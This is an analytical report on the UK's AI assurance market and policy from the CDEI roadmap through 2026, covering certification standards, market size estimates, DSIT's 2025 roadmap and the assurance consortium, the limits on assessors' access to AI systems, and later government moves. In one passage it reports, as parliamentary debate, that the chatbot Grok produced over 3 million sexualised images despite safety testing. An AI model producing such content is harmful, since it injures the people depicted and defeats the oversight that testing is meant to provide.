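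DSIT offered regulators £10 million to build their AI skills and tools. It also asked 14 of them to publish their strategic approach to AI by the end of April 2024, covering risks, capability and plans for the coming year. This was some way short of the checkable requirements the CDEI had wanted from every regulator. For businesses, DSIT promised an introduction to assurance and a scheme called AI Management Essentials that would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI.

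### What became of the CDEI

The CDEI was part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, and then moved to DSIT. On 6 February 2024, the day of the consultation response, the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The UK government (2024) said the name highlighted the unit's role in developing tools for the responsible adoption of AI. Ian Murray (2025), a DSIT minister, told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name had not changed the unit's remit.

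The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 DSIT divided the unit's work among other teams, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced. The new AI Opportunities Unit took over work on the assurance market, the Government Digital Service took over work on responsible use of AI in the public sector, and a team working on digital inclusion took over research on public attitudes. DSIT said this put specialists closer to the people driving adoption.

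The government therefore didn't abandon assurance, but the body that had set the five-year goal was split up with almost two of the five years left. Under the roadmap, the CDEI had meant to build the market partly by working with police forces, councils and defence bodies on their own AI projects. After the split, different teams handled public sector AI and the assurance market.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

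Progress on standards and accreditation came mostly from outside government. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard the CDEI had recommended while it was still a draft, came out at the end of 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, including leadership, risk management, performance checks and continual improvement. Organisations can ask a certifier to audit them against the standard.

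UKAS then had to decide which certifiers were fit to do the auditing. In a pilot, it assessed them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard that requires bodies certifying management systems to be competent, consistent and impartial. As part of this, UKAS watched certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, adds requirements specific to AI management systems.

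In September 2025 seven certifiers were close to accreditation and twelve more were in a second group. UKAS granted the first accreditation to BSI, which is also the UK's national standards body, and BSI dates this to November 2025. No certifier therefore had UKAS accreditation for the standard until nearly two years after its publication. LRQA has since gained it, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that by December 2026 the pilot was over, accreditation had become routine, and applications were still open.

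The CDEI correctly expected a management standard to come first, followed by accreditation of the bodies that certify against it. It's much harder to show that its 2021 roadmap caused this. An international committee was already drafting the standard in 2021, and UKAS routinely accredits certifiers for new management standards. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch and American accreditation bodies had also accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, and they probably didn't need a British roadmap to do so. UKAS linked its own project to the government's 2025 roadmap.

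Professionalisation has moved more slowly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) was still examining whether and how to professionalise AI assurance nearly four years after the CDEI had promised a forum on the subject. In August 2026, UKAS for the first time accredited a body to certify individuals in this field. That body, PECB (2026), certifies implementers and auditors of AI management systems. An employer can now check that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor holds an accredited qualification. The scheme has no equivalent for people who test models for bias or try to break their safeguards.

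## What has the government built since 2024, and is the market working?

In November 2024, almost three years after the CDEI's roadmap, the government published its first measurement of the AI assurance market. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the UK. Together they employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of what they produced minus the inputs they bought. The figures come from a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics that Imperial College London dates to May 2024.

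### Who counts as a supplier

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms that sold assurance alongside other services, and 33 were in-house adopters, which use AI and do assurance work internally. The count leaves out universities and charities because they don't sell commercial services. Developers and in-house adopters together make up 49% of the total. A developer can sell a good testing tool to other companies, but it isn't the independent assessor that the CDEI thought buyers would need.

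Specialised firms and developers employed 96% of the workforce, leaving about 500 people at the other 215 firms. The CDEI had pictured established professional services firms selling assurance. If those firms are mostly in the diversified group, they had hardly begun to do so by 2024.

DSIT took the 84 specialists as a sign of rapid growth, because a 2023 government study had found 17. That would be a rise of about 120% a year, far above the growth Frontier expected for the whole market. Many of the specialists are tiny, which may explain some of the difference, but the two studies may also have searched in different ways.

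DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives 524 companies in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction, and does not explain the difference. Perhaps 161 covers only firms based in the UK, while 524 includes foreign firms that sell there. If so, fewer than a third of the suppliers are British, and the larger number is a poor measure of the domestic industry.

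### The forecasts for 2035

The 2024 report also forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. In the foreword, the technology secretary Peter Kyle said that it could pass that figure "if action is taken". Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says that the market would reach it by growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers persisted. The body of DSIT's report says the same. So £6.53 billion is roughly what to expect without much new policy, and reaching it wouldn't show that the policy had worked.

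The market would have to grow about 18.5% a year to go from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035 ((6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1). In 2025, DSIT gave a new forecast of £18.8 billion for 2035 if the UK overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30.5% a year, and the 2025 roadmap contains no calculation to support the forecast.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the entire UK AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The sector had doubled in a year, so annual growth of 30.5% isn't absurd. But if assurance grows only as fast as the AI sector, that sector would have to reach about £220 billion by 2035 for assurance to reach £18.8 billion.

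Nobody seems to have measured the market since the 2024 estimate. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the market as growing fast but still used that estimate for its size.

### Why buyers hold back

Frontier thought both supply and demand were below their potential. DSIT estimated the gap between the market's turnover and customers' potential spending at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a range so wide that it mainly reflects uncertainty about demand.

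Frontier named four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. A positive externality is a benefit to people outside the transaction. For example, when a letting agency pays someone to test its tenant-screening software, much of the benefit goes to tenants whom the software would otherwise have wrongly rejected, and they pay nothing towards the test. Because the agency counts only its own gains, it will buy less testing than would be worthwhile for everyone together. It may do so even if it understands assurance well and knows an excellent auditor.

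DSIT's other research suggests that many organisations do not yet have that level of understanding. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing UK regulations. Almost all (98%) had heard of risk assessment, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming. As in 2021, most customers for assurance wanted to protect their reputation. DSIT also cited a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, which suggested that more British customers were looking to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law, when they sought assurance. This is a small piece of evidence that legal obligations, even foreign ones, create demand for assurance.

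Frontier suggested five areas for policy: awareness, incentives to buy assurance, accreditation of products and professionals, research funding, and consortiums. DSIT has acted on most of these, but it has done the least about incentives, which bear most directly on the externality.

### AI Management Essentials

In 2024 DSIT's main plan for raising demand was to provide information. It proposed an AI Assurance Platform, a website that would bring guidance and tools together. It also turned AI Management Essentials, which it had planned as a minimum standard for companies selling AI, into a free self-assessment. The tool would draw on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST to set a baseline that small companies could use.

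DSIT also hoped to build the tool into government procurement in the medium term. This was probably the most promising part of the plan, because it would have given companies seeking public contracts a reason to complete the assessment, whatever they thought of assurance, although their answers would still have been self-reported.

The 2025 roadmap's list of government actions includes neither the tool nor the platform, and techUK's stocktake a year later covers only the actions on that list. The procurement plan seems to have lapsed, at least as a priority.

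### The 2025 roadmap

DSIT had promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024. In January 2025, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan committed it to supporting the assurance ecosystem, which techUK identifies as commitment 29. The roadmap came out on 3 September 2025, and the minister, Clark (2025), told Parliament that it built on the action plan.

DSIT identified four barriers. Customers couldn't judge the quality of assurance services. Firms struggled to find people who combined technical, legal and ethical skills, and existing courses didn't provide a clear route into the work. Assessors often couldn't get enough information about the systems they were supposed to check. Developers and assessors had few places to work together on new methods for more capable AI.

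For quality, DSIT considered three routes:

| Route | Who or what earns the mark | Advantage | DSIT's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual assessor | Customers can see who has the right skills, and newcomers get a career path | Needs training and an agreed scope first |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of doing bias audits | Makes services more consistent between providers | Slow, costly, and hard to update as methods improve |
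| Accreditation | A firm that tests, inspects or certifies | Gives the firm credibility at home and abroad | Too few standards, and services too varied for general requirements |

DSIT chose to start with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two. A provider may combine a bias audit, a security test and a document review differently for each client, so a certificate for one method covers only part of the job. Like the CDEI, DSIT worried about certifying methods before experts agreed on them. In cyber security, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

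An individual's training is useful across many kinds of job, and DSIT could borrow from the UK Cyber Security Council's common framework for judging cyber security professionals. But DSIT thought it might be too early to set up a regulated profession. It wanted a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first, and suggested AI auditing as the first specialism to certify because it was relatively mature.

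This approach makes sense for the skills problem, but it does less to address the other barriers. A certified auditor can still work for a client who withholds the training data, or lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. DSIT also left the certification of AI products out of scope, so none of the three routes would give a buyer direct evidence that a particular system works.

### What DSIT delivered

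The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the September 2025 roadmap. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. The other core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute, and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. techUK runs an industry advisory group. BSI sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in how the profession develops.

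The consortium has five workstreams, for which BCS lists these first-year results:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements on the information that assessors should receive
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- a paper on how the profession could grow and eventually gain formal recognition.

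The initial term is one year, so these are due by about June 2027. In September 2026 techUK described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way, and BCS's account of the consortium lists no finished documents.

DSIT used the money differently from how it had announced. In its 2025 roadmap, it promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. But on 21 January 2026, it signed a contract with NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. According to the contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT (£12.6 million with it) and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it without a competition, on the grounds that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work.

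NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said it would deliver the fund's objectives. If the contract came out of the £11 million, it left at most £500,000 for anyone else. DSIT may have found extra money, though, since the AI minister listed the fund and the centre as separate measures in a parliamentary answer that March (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The fund doesn't appear to have held an open round in the spring, because techUK's agenda for late September still included the question of what it should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

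There is a good case for the centre, because better ways to measure AI systems would help every assessor and no single firm has much reason to pay for them. The CDEI had also wanted measurement standards to be a priority. But grants would have funded assurance firms and their new products directly, whereas the centre can help them only indirectly, by supporting their work and validating the results. Its performance targets are also modest. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three events, but not how many new tools reach the market or whether anyone uses them.

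### Quality and access

The evidence on the quality of assurance is thin. DSIT relied on a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group. In 2024 it wrote that 38% of the AI governance tools that the Forum assessed "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics that could cause harm. In 2025 it suggested that as much as 38% of AI governance tools "may utilise" such metrics. The 2024 wording is more careful, because the 38% counts guides that merely mention a bad metric and covers only the tools that the Forum assessed. Those tools may not resemble the services sold in the UK, so the figure is a reason to worry about quality but can't be used to estimate how many British assurance services are faulty.

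DSIT also said in 2025 that no UKAS-accredited organisation was issuing the existing certifications in AI assurance skills. The accreditation UKAS has granted since covers only AI management systems and the people who work on them, so a customer who wants a bias audit must still choose a provider mostly by reputation.

Access is a more basic problem, because even a skilled assessor can't test what a company won't show. Depending on the job, an assessor may need the training data, the model's parameters, its outputs, records of updates or documents about its management. Companies may refuse because they want to guard trade secrets, would rather get on with the product or don't realise that the system is risky. Some also worry that revealing more than they need to could weaken the system's security.

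Some of this has technical solutions. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which let an outsider evaluate a system without taking away its data. DSIT planned to have the consortium map what assessors need, develop guidelines from that, and look later for ways to get companies to follow them, but neither the plan nor the pilot gives assessors a right of access.

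Developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers, which DSIT says may be partly because they have good access. But participants in its focus groups thought that assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy.

Even AISI, which tests the most advanced models for the government, has no legal power to demand access to them. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that ministers had been working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Small assurance firms have much less bargaining power than AISI.

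### Is voluntary demand enough?

techUK sees demand "accelerating from every direction". It points to investors who ask for assurance evidence before they put money in, insurers who consider it when deciding on coverage, and procurement teams that write AI governance into contracts. These are plausible sources of demand, and they don't depend on legislation. But techUK represents the industry, and it gave no figures. They also mostly protect the investor, the insurer or the buyer. A tenant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects isn't party to any of those contracts.

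The consortium may do little to change this. Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed it, saying the institute's research had found that a professionalised sector would help developers and deployers demonstrate trustworthiness. That is useful to companies that already want to do so, but the others need another reason to pay for assurance.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It argued that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, though deployers often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a fault. The committee asked for an AI Bill, a new regulator, and bans on the most dangerous uses. Its recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers,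 according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

The committee was mainly concerned with people's rights, but its proposals would also affect the assurance market. A developer with a legal duty to look for harm would need evidence that it had done so. Outside assessors could provide some of that evidence, which would give the developer a reason to grant them access.

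Ministers had already set out their alternative on 20 May 2026. In an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, Narayan told MPs that to make AI development responsible, the government was building expertise in AISI, developing the assurance sector, and "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use". The last of these means that existing law applies where someone uses AI. For example, financial regulation covers a bank's use of AI. When the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's testing hadn't stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, Narayan replied that many of those images were already illegal. He also pointed to new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

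Existing law can also create demand for assurance, so the government does not rely on voluntary assurance alone. An employer who may face a discrimination claim, for example, has a reason to check its recruitment software. But the laws that apply when a system is used mostly make the deployer responsible, while the developer has the evidence. A large bank may be able to insist on seeing that evidence, but a letting agency with twenty staff probably can't and will have to take the supplier's word.

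I think that is a stronger argument for duties on developers than for compulsory certification. DSIT was right that certifying unsettled methods could give false confidence, and making certificates compulsory would spread it further. The government could require developers to give customers and their assessors adequate evidence even without agreement on the right measure of bias.

### The Burnham government

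Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised technology policy in his first week. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for it across government. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has taken over most of DSIT's work on business and technology. Narayan kept the AI brief in a more senior post, shared between that department and the Cabinet Office, and now attends Cabinet.

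Narayan's tone has changed more than the law has. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, he said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October he told Parliament that the country couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He announced plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents and said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify companies' claims. He didn't mention the commercial assurance market.

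The government had two months to reply to the human rights committee's report. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments. The government had also still not fulfilled its promise in the 2024 King's Speech to put binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It still thought that the UK could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance.

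On 30 November, Burnham proposed four international guardrails for AI, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Budget had put another £500 million into a package covering frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. That is many times the size of the assurance fund. Burnham also offered AI companies independent evaluation of their models by AISI.
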